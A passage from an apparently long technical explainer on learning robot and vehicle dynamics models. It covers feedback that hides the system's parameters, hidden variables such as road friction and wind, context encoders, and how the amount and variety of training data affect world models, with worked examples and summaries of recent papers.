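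The theorem also requires the information matrix, built from the visible states and the commands together, to have an inverse. A driver who always reacts to the car in the same way can break this condition even when every state is visible.

### When the commands follow the motion

Suppose a bumper car drives along a line painted on the floor, and let x be its sideways distance from the line. In a simplified model,

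x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

where u is the steering command and w a random disturbance. The driver steers back in proportion to the distance, so u(t) = −k x(t). Substituting this into the model gives

x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + w(t)

The recording therefore determines only a − bk, not a and b separately. Suppose the true values are a = 1 and b = 0.5, with k = 1. The car stays off the line until someone steers it back, and each correction halves its distance from the line. A model with a = 0.5 and b = 0 fits the recording equally well, because a − bk is still 0.5, but in that model the car returns to the line by itself and steering does nothing.

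The information matrix has entries Σx², −kΣx² and k²Σx². Its determinant, Σx² × k²Σx² − (kΣx²)², is zero however long the recording is. Testing on held-out data from the same driver does not help, because both models make the same predictions at every step and their rollouts also agree.

The difference appears when a controller uses the model to choose its own actions. Under the second model, steering has no benefit, so the controller leaves the wheel alone. If the disturbances have variance 1, this model predicts that the car will typically be about 1.15 units from the line. Nothing brings the real car back, so the disturbances accumulate, and after 100 steps it is typically 10 units away.

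### Small random inputs

An experimenter can break the link between state and command by adding a small random signal e to the steering, so that u(t) = −k x(t) + e(t). The model becomes

x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + b e(t) + w(t)

Because e is independent of x and w, its effect on the next state reveals b. Once b is known, a follows. With N steps, the standard error of b is the size of the disturbance divided by the size of the random signal and by √N. For the numbers in the example, at ten steps a second:

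| Standard deviation of e | Steps needed to estimate b to within 0.05 | Time | Increase in typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 67 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 2.7 minutes | 3% |
| 1 | 400 | 40 seconds | 12% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 seconds | 41% |

Doubling the size of the random signal cuts the data needed to a quarter, but the car wanders more. This hardly matters on an empty floor, but next to a wall the few largest excursions matter more than the typical one, so an experimenter has to use small signals and record for longer.

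The experimenter can also change how the car is driven. If a second driver corrects less sharply, with k = 0.6, the recording gives a − 0.6b = 0.7. Combining this with a − b = 0.5 from the first driver gives b = 0.5 and a = 1. People react late and steer imprecisely, so real recordings are rarely as uninformative as the example, but this accidental variation may still be too small or missing where it matters most.

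### World models that ignore the steering

One such place is the area around an obstacle. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which are dynamics models that learn from camera images and predict a compressed description of the next image. They began with a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data mixed expert and random steering but excluded every drive that ended in a collision.

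These data were densest near the obstacle, but steering varied little there because the selection kept only drives that turned away in time. With so little variation to learn from, the trained model responded weakly to steering in this area, although steering affected the real vehicle the same way everywhere. The model also responded weakly far from the obstacle, where data were sparse.

The usual safeguard is a detector that rejects any action that takes the model too far from its training data. Yu and colleagues found that such a detector can fail when the model ignores steering. If the model predicts nearly the same result for a dangerous command as for a safe one, the detector treats the dangerous command as familiar. They proved a condition under which this happens. Let d be the difference between a new command and a recorded one. Suppose the true result changes by at least m × d and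 the predicted result by at most L × d, with L smaller than m. If the model's error for the recorded command is ε, its error for the new one is at least (m − L)d − ε, while the detector's score can rise by at most an amount proportional to L × d.

For example, if m = 1, L = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the prediction error is at least 0.43 for a command that differs from the recorded one by 0.6. Suppose the detector's score rises by as much as the prediction changes, and the recorded command scores 0.2 below the rejection threshold. The new command raises the score by at most 0.12, so the detector accepts it.

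Their remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the model's response to steering falls below a set level in well-covered parts of the data. The penalty makes predictions for unfamiliar commands look unfamiliar, so that the detector can reject them, but it does not teach the model the correct response, which the data do not contain. The team tested it on a real robot, using 60 minutes of collision-free driving as training data. A random policy chose the commands, and the detector could overrule them. Across three kinds of detector, the success rate rose from 24 to 38 per cent, from 90 to 100 per cent, and from 15 to 75 per cent, with 50 trials each.

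World models for robot arms show a similar weakness. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that had been pretrained on robot data and then trained on expert demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks. They compared each model's predictions with the simulator's results, both for expert actions and for other feasible actions. Every model had a larger error on the other actions, by 0.022 to 0.048 m. This measure combines errors in the gripper's path with a fixed penalty for videos in which the robot or the scene breaks down.

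The team also trained versions of the models on a wider range of actions, including slightly altered demonstrations, the actions of imperfect policies and actions drawn from everything the arm could feasibly do. With the same number of training updates, this reduced error by 19 per cent for Cosmos-Predict2.5 and 24 per cent for DreamDojo, averaged over expert and non-expert actions.

### Learning from feedback with a known controller

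Random inputs leave another effect of feedback in place. A controller reacts to its sensor readings, including any errors in them, so its commands become correlated with the noise. Suppose the reading is y = b u + v, where v is a slowly changing error, and the controller sets u = r − k y, where r is a signal that the experimenter adds. Fitting y directly to u gives, with unlimited data,

(b σr² − k σv²) / (σr² + k² σv²)

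where σr and σv are the sizes of the added signal and the error. Take b = 0.5 and k = 1 again. With no added signal the fit gives −1, which is −1/k and describes the controller instead of the system. If the added signal is as large as the error, the fit gives −0.25, still with the wrong sign. If it is ten times as large, the fit gives 0.485. The number of readings does not appear in the formula, so more of them cannot help. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, make the general point that direct fits to feedback data can miss the true system even with infinite data.

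An experimenter who knows the controller can avoid the problem by fitting y to the added signal r. Because r is independent of the error, the error averages out and the fitted coefficient approaches b/(1 + bk), which is 1/3 here. With k = 1, solving for b gives 0.5.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni et al., 2026) extends this idea to neural networks. A network learns how the whole loop responds to the added signal, and a copy of the known controller then converts the result into a model of the system alone. If the controller is stable, in a sense the paper defines, the method can represent every system that the controller keeps stable and no others. It can therefore learn a system that would be unstable without its controller, such as a drone. In the paper's experiments, the method succeeded on such systems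 where ordinary methods diverged, and it did better than direct fitting when the added signal was weak.

For linear systems the estimate converges to the truth whatever the pattern of the noise over time, provided the added signal is varied enough and the network can represent the true system. For nonlinear systems an error remains that is roughly proportional to the square of the noise. The method also needs an exact description of the controller and a record of the added signal, and ordinary recordings of people driving include neither.

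## What happens when something that shapes the motion is not measured?

A hidden variable affects the motion but is not among the model's inputs. Examples are road friction, the weight of the bumper car's passenger and the wind around a drone. Two drives can start from the same measured state, with the same commands, and still end differently because a hidden variable differs. The model has to make the same prediction for both.

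### Averaging over the hidden variable

Let h be the hidden variable and w the random disturbance, so that

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), h) + w(t)

Suppose a model predicts the value p whenever the state is x and the action is u. Over all moments with that state and action, its mean squared error is

(p − average of f)² + variance of f + variance of w

The average and variance of f are taken over the values of h in the data. Only the first term depends on p, so the best prediction is the average of f. More data improve the estimate of that average, which drives the first term towards zero. The other two terms, the variances of f and w, are the error floor. The variance of w would remain even if the model were given h, so the hidden variable adds the variance of f to the floor.

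If an unmeasured variable h has one value in a share s of the data and another in the rest, and the two values lead to outcomes f₁ and f₂, then h adds s(1 − s)(f₁ − f₂)² to the mean squared error. This is largest when the shares are equal. The best prediction is the average outcome, which also depends on the shares, so it changes if new data contain a different mix of h, even though the physics has not changed.

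### Stopping on a dry road and on ice

A car braking as hard as it can from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². From 20 m/s (72 km/h), it stops in 23 m on a dry road with a μ of 0.9, but needs 102 m on an icy road with a μ of 0.2.

Suppose a one-step model predicts how much speed the car loses in a tenth of a second of full braking. The true loss is 0.88 m/s on the dry road and 0.20 m/s on ice. If the training data contain equal shares of both, the model learns the average, 0.54 m/s, which corresponds to a friction coefficient of 0.55. A rollout then predicts that the car stops in 37 m, although no car in the data stopped in that distance. The prediction is 14 m too long for the dry road and 65 m too short for ice.

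| Share of icy moments in the data | Friction the model learns | Predicted stopping distance | Floor on the typical error in speed lost per 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 23 m | 0 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 25 m | 0.21 m/s |
| 50% | 0.55 | 37 m | 0.34 m/s |
| 90% | 0.27 | 76 m | 0.21 m/s |
| 100% | 0.20 | 102 m | 0 |

If an engineer starts with dry-road data and adds an equal amount of ice data, the dataset doubles, but the model's dry-road prediction goes from correct (first row) to 14 m off (third row).

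The table gives shares of recorded moments, which can differ a lot from shares of stops. A stop on ice lasts 10.2 seconds and a dry one 2.3 seconds, so in a dataset with equal numbers of each, 82 per cent of the recorded moments are on ice. The model then learns a friction coefficient of 0.33 and predicts a stopping distance of 62 m.

If dry and icy moments are equally common, a hundred independent moments bring the squared error within about 1 per cent of its floor, after which the learning curve looks flat. But moments from one drive are not independent, because the surface usually stays the same throughout. Suppose each drive is on one surface, dry or icy with equal probability. After 20 drives of equal length, the icy share is typically about 11 percentage points from a half, and the learned friction is off by about 0.08. Reducing this error takes more drives, because making the same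 20 longer would not change the icy share.

Some models predict a spread of outcomes as well as an average. Such a model could correctly give 0.88 and 0.20 m/s as the two possible speed losses over the next tenth of a second. But if a rollout draws one of these at random at every step, the draws average out over the stop. The simulated stopping distances would cluster within about 5 m of 37 m, with almost none near 102 m. To estimate the risk correctly, the rollout must sample one surface at the start and use it for the whole stop.

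### Battery voltage and track condition

Researchers have for years attributed model error to hidden variables. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, raced a one-fifth scale car around a dirt track. A human pilot recorded 30 minutes of training data, from slow laps to deliberate slides. The team fitted a 25-term model, with most terms taken from the equations of a bicycle model, and a small neural network. On held-out data, the 25-term model explained 68 per cent of the variation in the quantities it predicted, and the network explained 78 per cent.

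Williams and colleagues attributed the significant inaccuracies of both models to hidden variables such as track condition and battery voltage. Both are plausible causes, since a weaker battery produces less force from the same throttle command, and a dirt surface changes as cars drive over it. But the team did not measure either one or test how much of the error it caused. The models were still good enough for some fast driving. With the network, the car completed every counter-clockwise lap at the highest speed setting, but only 76 per cent of the clockwise ones.

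### A quadrotor that flew worse with 50 times the data

*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) reports a case in which more data came with much worse performance. A simulated quadrotor had to fly through five gates while the wind changed without warning. It had no wind sensor, and its state included only its position, orientation, speed and rotation.

The study used three environments, each with a fixed set of wind conditions. In the second, the air was either still or moved in one of two patterns, with winds of 2 m/s and 5 m/s from different directions at set reference heights. The simulator switched to a different condition after a random interval of 15 to 45 time steps.

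Murillo-González and Liu compared two models. The standard model used five neural networks, each predicting the average and spread of the next change in state. The situation-aware model used the same networks with an extra input, a symbol for the current conditions. An algorithm produces this symbol by estimating how long the current conditions have lasted, and it detects a change when new transitions fit badly with recent ones. It describes each situation by how states, commands and next states vary together, and stores these descriptions in a library. During a test flight the library is fixed, and the algorithm selects the closest match.

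Both models learned from recorded transitions and then flew with the same kind of predictive controller. These are the rewards in the second environment, over ten flights, where a higher reward is better:

| Model | 100,000 transitions | 5 million transitions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 278.83 | 64.19 | −77% |
| Situation-aware | 280.27 | 190.65 | −32% |

The two models were almost equal with the small dataset. Both did worse with the large one, but the situation-aware model earned about three times as much reward as the other. Across all three environments, its advantage grew from 34.2 to 43.6 per cent.

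Murillo-González and Liu hypothesize that the larger dataset contains more hidden factors, because the robot experiences more wind patterns, and that these confuse the learning. They did not test this, and the simplest version of it is hard to accept. The wind switches about every 30 steps, so even 100,000 transitions include more than 3,000 spells of wind, or over 1,000 for each of the three conditions. The small dataset therefore probably contained each condition many times.

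Averaging over h does not by itself explain the result either, because more data should not raise the error above its floor if the mix of winds stays the same. The mix may have changed at particular heights or speeds, since wind strength in two of the conditions depends on height. The lower reward could also come from how the networks trained on the larger dataset, or from chance, since there were only ten flights. Reward also depends on the controller, so a lower reward need not mean a larger prediction error.

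The situation-aware model was also trained with a loss that gives more weight to rare situations, so the symbol may not account for all of the model's advantage. The symbol may also have been unreliable, because the algorithm was set to require 40 observations before defining a new situation, and many winds would have ended sooner.

The same method did well on a wheeled robot. In simulation, on four terrains of increasing difficulty, the robot reached its goal in 86 to 100 per cent of missions with the symbol, and in 56 to 86 per cent when the networks received the same inputs without it. A simple geometric model of the robot's motion succeeded in 82 to 100 per cent of missions, so on these terrains the symbol mainly made up for the neural network's weaknesses. On a real course of mulch, grass, mud and concrete, only the situation-aware model succeeded in all ten trials.

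### Inferring the hidden variable from recent motion

The situation symbol is one form of a more general remedy, which is to infer the unmeasured variable from recent motion. Drivers do this when they feel the car slide under braking and conclude that the road is slippery. A car that has braked hard for the past second has lost 8.8 m/s on a dry road but 2.0 m/s on ice, so a model can work out the surface from the car's recent speeds. The model then needs to average only over the values of h that fit the recent motion, which lowers the error floor.

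Noisy readings can still identify the surface, but it takes more of them. Suppose the noise in each reading of lost speed is 0.69 m/s, as large as the difference between the two surfaces. If both surfaces were equally likely at first, one reading typically moves the odds to only 1.6 to 1 in favour of the right one, and ten readings typically move them to about 150 to 1.

The simplest method is to give the network the last few states and actions as additional inputs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) did this for a simulated Volvo XC90 in *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing*. They trained on 70 minutes of driving at seven friction levels from 0.4 to 1.0, then tested on a track whose six corners had levels in between, such as 0.45 and 0.75. The typical error in sideways speed was 0.014 m/s, lower than the 0.022 m/s on held-out data from the training levels, so the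 network was accurate at new friction levels within the training range. The team did not train a version without the history, so the experiment does not show how much the history contributed.

A context encoder compresses the history first. It is a network that turns the last K states and actions into a short list of numbers, z, called the context. The dynamics model then predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z. Usually both networks train together. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination*, as in many such methods, the encoder learns by minimising the average of

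‖o(t+1) − f(o(t), a(t), z(t))‖²

where o is what the robot observes and a is its action. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses this loss to capture changes in quantities such as gravity and friction. Nobody has to tell the encoder what friction is. If friction affects the next state and the history contains evidence of it, putting that evidence into z lowers the loss.

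*Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a context can contain. The study simulated a robot arm carrying a cube of unknown mass. An encoder reads 12 time steps (240 milliseconds) of joint positions, speeds and torques, and outputs four numbers. These adjust two networks that calculate the arm's inertia and potential energy, from which the equations of motion follow. The training masses ranged from 0.1 to 2 kg. In the test, the mass rose from 0.1 to 4 kg while the arm traced a figure of eight, and each model predicted the cube's position 300 milliseconds ahead.

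| Model | Error at 0.1–2 kg | Error at 2–4 kg (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' model | 4.9 cm | 6.8 cm |
| Recurrent network, no physics | 7.5 cm | 11.2 cm |
| Physics-based network, no context | 7.0 cm | 25.8 cm |

The model without a context had learned a single compromise for all cube masses, and its error more than tripled for heavier cubes. Lee and colleagues tested whether their own model used the context by taking a moment with a 3 kg cube and substituting the average context for a 0.1 kg cube. The model then predicted that the arm would drift upwards, as if the cube were light, and its error reached 25.8 cm. When the mass jumped from 0.1 to 2 kg mid-movement, the model's estimates of gravity and inertia at the shoulder covered 90 per cent of the change within 200 milliseconds.

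The comparison is limited because the networks differed greatly in size and the new model used the true masses to organise its contexts during training, though not during the test. A simulator supplies the masses automatically, but someone recording a real robot would have to weigh every load.

With a context, more data can help again, because the model can learn each condition separately. The theory of linear systems makes this precise for unlabeled recordings from several systems. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) studies a case where each recording is too short to identify its own system, but many recordings together can identify all of them. More recordings can make up for short ones only above a minimum length, however. According to *Tensor Decompositions Meet Control Theory* (2023), a recording needs at least s steps, where s is roughly the number of steps commands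 need to reach every state and sensor readings need to reveal it. With shorter recordings, even a single system cannot be uniquely identified. The paper's algorithm needs 6(s + 1) steps, and the number of recordings it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### When recent motion carries no trace

A context encoder cannot recover information that its inputs lack. Suppose the driver in the stopping example has been braking gently, at a tenth of g. Both surfaces can supply that force, so the car slows at the same rate on each and the history is the same. The odds stay even, and the model again predicts 37 m for an emergency stop. With real tyres, the level of friction slightly affects the measurements even in gentle driving, but noise easily hides the effect. Similarly, in the arm experiment, the contexts for different masses largely overlapped before the arm lifted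 the cube and separated only afterwards. The contexts also showed no visible sign of the position of the cube's centre of mass, which changed the torques in the training data by only about 5 per cent as much as the mass did.

An encoder could also learn a misleading clue. If people in the training data brake more gently on ice out of caution, the encoder could treat gentle braking as evidence of ice. This would lower its error on recordings of human drivers, but gentle braking would no longer indicate ice once a controller chooses the braking.

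*When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measures "predictive headroom", the information that the unmeasured variable h adds about the next state when the model already knows the current state and action. If this headroom is near zero, even an encoder that infers h perfectly can barely improve one-step predictions on those data.

One test used a small grid world in which a hidden wind pushes a randomly moving agent. Averaged evenly over the interior of the grid, knowing the wind improved predictions of the agent's movement by 0.87 nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Averaged over the places the agent actually visited, the improvement was only 0.08 nats. One reason is that an agent against the downwind wall cannot be blown any further, so the wind matters less there. The larger reason is that the agent's position already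 reveals the wind that carried it there. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps erased this evidence and raised the improvement to 0.72 nats.

In another test, each action failed with a hidden probability. The headroom was about 0.06 wherever the researchers measured it, because a single step depends little on the failure rate.

A low headroom can therefore mean that the state already reveals h, or that h hardly matters in the recorded situations. In the second case, leaving h unmeasured can still cause errors when the robot does something new. Smirnov and colleagues note that planning may need predictions for states and actions that are rare in the data. For example, if a car has only braked gently in the recorded data, knowing the friction barely improves predictions there, but it matters in an emergency stop.

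Inference from motion also relies only on the past. At 20 m/s, a 240-millisecond window covers less than 5 m of road, so it cannot reveal a patch of ice 30 m ahead. Lee and colleagues hold the context fixed throughout each rollout, so their model does not forecast changes either. Murillo-González and Liu suggest using cameras to detect a change of terrain before it affects the robot's motion. They also warn that their model will perform worse in conditions unlike any in its library, because the algorithm can only choose the closest known situation.

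### Supplying the hidden variable directly

Another remedy is to obtain h from a source other than the motion. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues, 2026) treats damage to a vehicle as the hidden variable. A health monitor describes the damage, such as a broken axle, in text, and a language model turns the description into numbers for the dynamics model. The damaged vehicle then does not have to drive around to collect data about itself.

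On simulated vehicles, the model's mean squared error was 0.50, against 1.59 for a similar network trained only on healthy vehicles. But the gap was about as large on undamaged vehicles, 0.45 against 1.38, so most of it cannot come from information about the damage. Deliberately wrong descriptions raised the model's error by only 4 to 29 per cent, probably because it also receives the last two seconds of motion, which already reveal much of the damage.

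## When does adding different data help, and when does it hurt?

Recordings of a new terrain, speed or machine contain information that more of the same driving lacks, but they also give the model more behaviour to fit. If the model is too simple to fit all of it, or can't distinguish the conditions, the new data can make its predictions worse for the original conditions.

### A straight line through a tyre curve

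In the brush model, a tyre's side force as a fraction of its friction limit is

g(z) = 3z − 3z² + z³

where, as before, z = 1 means a full slide. Suppose an engineer replaces this curve with a straight line through zero, force = s × z, as many simple vehicle models do. Least squares gives the slope

s = Σ z g(z) / Σ z²

If every reading comes from a gentle turn at z = 0.1, where the true force is 0.271, the slope is 2.71 and the line is exact at that point. If she adds an equal number of readings from full slides at z = 1, where the force is 1, the slope becomes

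(0.1 × 0.271 + 1 × 1) / (0.1² + 1²) = 1.02

The prediction for the gentle turn falls from 0.271 to 0.102, although the tyre has not changed and every reading is correct.

| Share of readings from slides | Slope | Prediction at z = 0.1 (true value 0.271) | Prediction at z = 1 (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.71 | 0.271 | 2.71 |
| 1% | 1.85 | 0.185 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 0.114 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 0.102 | 1.02 |

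The formula weights each reading by z², so one reading at z = 1 counts as much as a hundred at z = 0.1. That is why a 1 per cent share of slides moves the slope halfway to 1.

The error can make a controller turn the car too sharply. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, z = 0.1 gives a sideways acceleration of 0.24 g. A controller that relies on the slope of 1.02 would choose z = 0.27 to produce that acceleration, and the car would turn at 0.54 g. But in a full slide, the new line is far more accurate than the old one, so whether the added readings helped depends on how the car will be driven. More readings in the same proportions would leave the slope at 1.02 and would not reduce the error.

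A slightly more flexible model avoids the compromise. The curve 2.9z − 1.9z² passes through both points exactly, so the slide data no longer worsens the prediction for the gentle turn. The curve is still wrong where there are no readings. At z = 0.5, it predicts 0.975 when the true force is 0.875, and correcting this requires both readings from the middle of the range and a cubic term. A flexible model also needs inputs that determine the force. The same slip angle gives a different z on a wet road, so a model given the slip angle but not the friction still has to average over the friction's possible values.

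### Borrowing data from a similar car

An engineer with few recordings of her own car might add recordings of a similar one. *Learning Dynamical Systems by Leveraging Data from Similar Systems* (Xin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) analyses this choice for linear systems, using weighted least squares, which can give data from the similar system less weight than data from the system of interest. The added data reduce the error due to noise but introduce error due to the difference between the systems.

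The trade is easy to calculate when only one number is unknown. Suppose the engineer has N readings from her own car and M from the similar one, each with noise of standard deviation σ, and the two cars' true values differ by Δ. Pooling all the readings equally lowers her expected squared error if

Δ² < σ² (1/N + 1/M)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the measured difference between the two cars. Equal pooling therefore pays as long as the true difference is smaller than the typical error in measuring it. She does best by giving each borrowed reading the weight

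q = 1 / (1 + M Δ²/σ²)

The table shows her typical error, in units of σ, when Δ is a tenth of σ and she borrows 1,000 readings. The best weight is then 1/11.

| Readings from her own car | Own data only | Equal pooling | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

Pooling the data with equal weight halves the error when she has 25 readings of her own and raises it by about 70 per cent when she has 1,000. With the best weight, borrowed data never raises the error, but choosing that weight requires knowing Δ. Xin and colleagues derived an error bound that she can compute from upper limits on the noise and on the difference, and use to set the weight. *Identifying the Dynamics of a System by Leveraging Data from Similar Systems* (2022) notes that the same question arises with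 a single machine. After a fault changes how the machine moves, its old recordings become data from a similar system, and the engineer must decide whether to keep them.

### Variety against volume

In a simulated cable study, Streloke and colleagues varied the amount and variety of training data separately. A gripper moved one cable across another, and the model predicted the motion of both. Training sets contained 371 to 24,000 scenes and one to eight categories of gripper motion, such as random waypoints, smooth curves, loops and bursts. The test motions were circles, sine waves and jerky movements, which no training set contained.

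With one category, the error of a six-second rollout fell from 5.26 cm at 371 scenes to 3.32 cm at 12,000, and then stopped falling. With eight categories it was already 2.66 cm at 2,968 scenes and reached 2.33 cm at 12,000. The team summarized 24 training runs with the formula

E(N, k) = a k^(−0.21) + c (N/1000)^(−0.50)

where N is the number of scenes and k the number of categories. The first term is a floor that depends only on variety. The reported errors imply that a is about 2.9 cm, which puts the floor at 2.9 cm for one category and 1.9 cm for eight. On this fit, no number of scenes from one category could match 2,968 scenes from eight. Variety has diminishing returns too, since halving the floor would take 2^(1/0.21), or about 27 times as many categories. Streloke and colleagues caution that some of the added categories resembled the test motions more than others, so the choice of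 motions may matter as well as their number.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of collecting data for a world model of a real robot arm. People operated the arm to complete set tasks, people moved objects around freely, or the arm played by itself. For robot play, a vision-language model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, and an existing policy attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision. The wording of the proposals was varied because unfamiliar wording makes the policy less predictable.

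With six hours of data from each source, the model trained on robot play had the lowest image error for all six kinds of event tested. Its advantage over the model trained on human demonstrations was 2 per cent for successful actions but 18 per cent for missed grasps. Demonstrations mostly show success, and models trained on them often predicted success when the real robot had failed. Increasing robot play to 30 hours lowered the error for every kind of event except collisions. Models trained on demonstrations gained little from more data, but the team collected only six hours of demonstrations, so that result covers a much shorter range.

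The model trained on human free play predicted five of the six kinds of event better than the model trained on demonstrations. But it was the worst at forecasting how often 18 policies would succeed, and its images were often blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that people's movements varied in ways that didn't match how policies move an arm.

In a third experiment, fine-tuning on data with too little variety made a model worse than not fine-tuning it. Pan, Du and colleagues (*FIDO the Robot Dog*, 2026) filmed people throwing a ball for a four-legged robot to fetch. They used the videos to fine-tune a vision-language model to predict a ball's path from its last five positions and an image of the scene. They tested it on badminton shuttlecocks and baseball pitches, which the fetch videos did not contain. The three fine-tuning sets were equal in size, and the most varied one held only 75 throws,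 or about two minutes of flight. Errors are relative to the length of the path.

| Fine-tuning data | Shuttlecock error | Baseball error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 2 throwers, 1 place | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 2 throwers, 3 places | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 18 throwers, 3 places | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning on throws by two people in one place raised the baseball error by about half, while fine-tuning on throws by 18 people in three places cut it by about a quarter. Pan and colleagues suggest that the original model had already learned a good deal about baseball from internet data, and that fine-tuning on two people's similar throws fitted it too closely to those throws. Some of the difference may come from who was throwing, because the two throwers were co-authors and the 18 were passers-by. The varied backgrounds probably contributed little on baseball, since a version that received only the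 ball's coordinates and no image did equally well.

### One truck on several terrains

Collecting driving data often means choosing between more time on one surface and a little time on several. Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains*, using a one-fifth scale truck and a dynamics model called OptCar. They first trained the model on about two million windows of simulated driving by many vehicles. They then fine-tuned one copy, the specialist, on 30 minutes of real road driving, and other copies on about five minutes each of road, gravel, grass and mulch, or 20 minutes in total.

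One of these copies also learned from synthetic data. For each terrain, the team fitted a bicycle model to the real recording and used it to simulate drives with random steering and random speeds up to 8 m/s. The simulations produced about 400,000 windows with plenty of sliding, compared with about 60,000 real windows. A model predictive controller then used each copy to follow a figure of eight. The table gives the truck's average distance from the path, in metres, at 6 m/s.

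| Fine-tuning data | Road | Wet, sloping grass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of road | 0.093 | 1.149 |
| 5 minutes on each of four terrains | 0.196 | 0.751 |
| The same, plus synthetic high-slip data | 0.106 | 0.625 |

Spreading the real data over four terrains cut the road driving data to a sixth, and the road error doubled. Adding synthetic data recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. On wet grass, the specialist's error was almost twice that of the copy trained on varied and synthetic data. At a low speed of 2 m/s, the choice of data hardly mattered, and all three copies stayed within 2 cm of the path on both surfaces.

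The wet grass was new to the specialist, but the other copies had trained on five minutes of grass. The result therefore shows the value of a few minutes on a similar surface, and is weaker evidence about terrain absent from a model's training data. A cart-pulling test is closer to that situation, because no training data included a cart. In that test, the error at 6 m/s was 0.229 m with the synthetic data and 0.319 m without it, but the team did not test the specialist. Each figure pools three 15-second runs.

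Like the calculated examples of Maheshwari and colleagues, the synthetic drives contain no new measurements. They can spread what the fitted bicycle models learned about grip across more examples, and here the models could learn about grip because the real recordings included manoeuvres at 6 m/s. The synthetic drives reduced the error by 46 per cent on the road but only 17 per cent on the wet slope, perhaps because they left out the pull of gravity on a slope. OptCar also receives the last five seconds of motion, from which it can infer the surface, so it doesn't have to compromise between road and grass.

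Training on mixed data does not always produce one model that is best everywhere. In *Verti-WM* (2026), which simulates off-road driving, a transformer trained on rigid ground had a position error of 0.44 m there after 16 steps, compared with 0.62 m for a network called NeSAM. When both were trained on mixed terrain, the transformer was still better on rigid ground, but NeSAM was better on soft ground and at transitions. The paper therefore combines the predictions of specialist models as the terrain changes.

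The rise in flat-ground rollout error in *Learning the Right Abstraction* may reflect a similar trade-off. When the share of training data rose from 20 to 40 per cent, that error almost doubled, but the error on soft ground halved, from 9.6 to 4.8 per cent of the distance. Chance could again account for part of these changes.

### Poor driving as training data

Wadekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards End-to-End Deep Learning for Autonomous Racing*, trained a network to steer a simulated racing car from camera images. More laps usually helped. On an oval-style track, the car drove stably at 30 mph after 10 laps of training data and at 70 mph after 65. Several times, though, adding laps made the driving worse, because the new laps contained what the team call "undesired driving patterns". An expert had to remove or correct those laps before the team retrained the network. The paper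 gives no figures for how much worse the driving became.

Some variety in the data was essential in the same experiment. When the training laps only followed the best line, the car typically crashed as soon as it strayed slightly. The team therefore recorded driving in both lanes, changing lanes, and drifting towards the edge before returning to the centre.

This network is a policy, which affects what counts as bad data. Suppose that at a certain bend a careful driver turns the wheels by 10 degrees, and in a quarter of the laps a careless driver turns them by only 4. A policy that minimises squared error learns to steer 8.5 degrees and runs wide. A dynamics model receives the steering angle as an input, so it can learn from the careless laps what happens at 4 degrees without worsening its prediction for 10. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) describes a finding by Shi and colleagues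 that, in human demonstrations for robots, variation in the speed of an action harmed policies, while variation in its position helped them. By the same reasoning, a range of speeds is useful to a dynamics model, because speed is part of the state it receives.

Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LDA-1B*, built a robot model around this difference. The network learns to choose actions and to predict their results, and each kind of data trains only the parts it suits. Good demonstrations train all parts, clumsy ones train only the prediction of what happens next, and videos without recorded actions train only the prediction of future images.

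In one test, the team recorded 100 demonstrations of each of two tasks and rated about a third of them low quality. They added these to the training data for π0.5, a policy that learns by imitation, and for their own model.

| Model and task | Good demonstrations only | Good and poor demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, put a pen in a box | 60% | 40% |
| LDA-1B, put a pen in a box | 70% | 80% |
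| π0.5, lift a lid with two arms | 50% | 40% |
| LDA-1B, lift a lid with two arms | 50% | 60% |

All the success rates are multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests about ten trials per rate, so most of these changes could be due to a single trial. A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained versions of the model on up to 30,000 hours of robot and human data and measured the error in their predicted actions on held-out robot recordings. A version that learned only to choose actions improved at first, then got worse as the team added lower-quality data. The full version kept improving, even when the last 10,000 hours were videos with no recorded actions. Neither experiment measured the error in the dynamics predictions.

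### Human video for a robot

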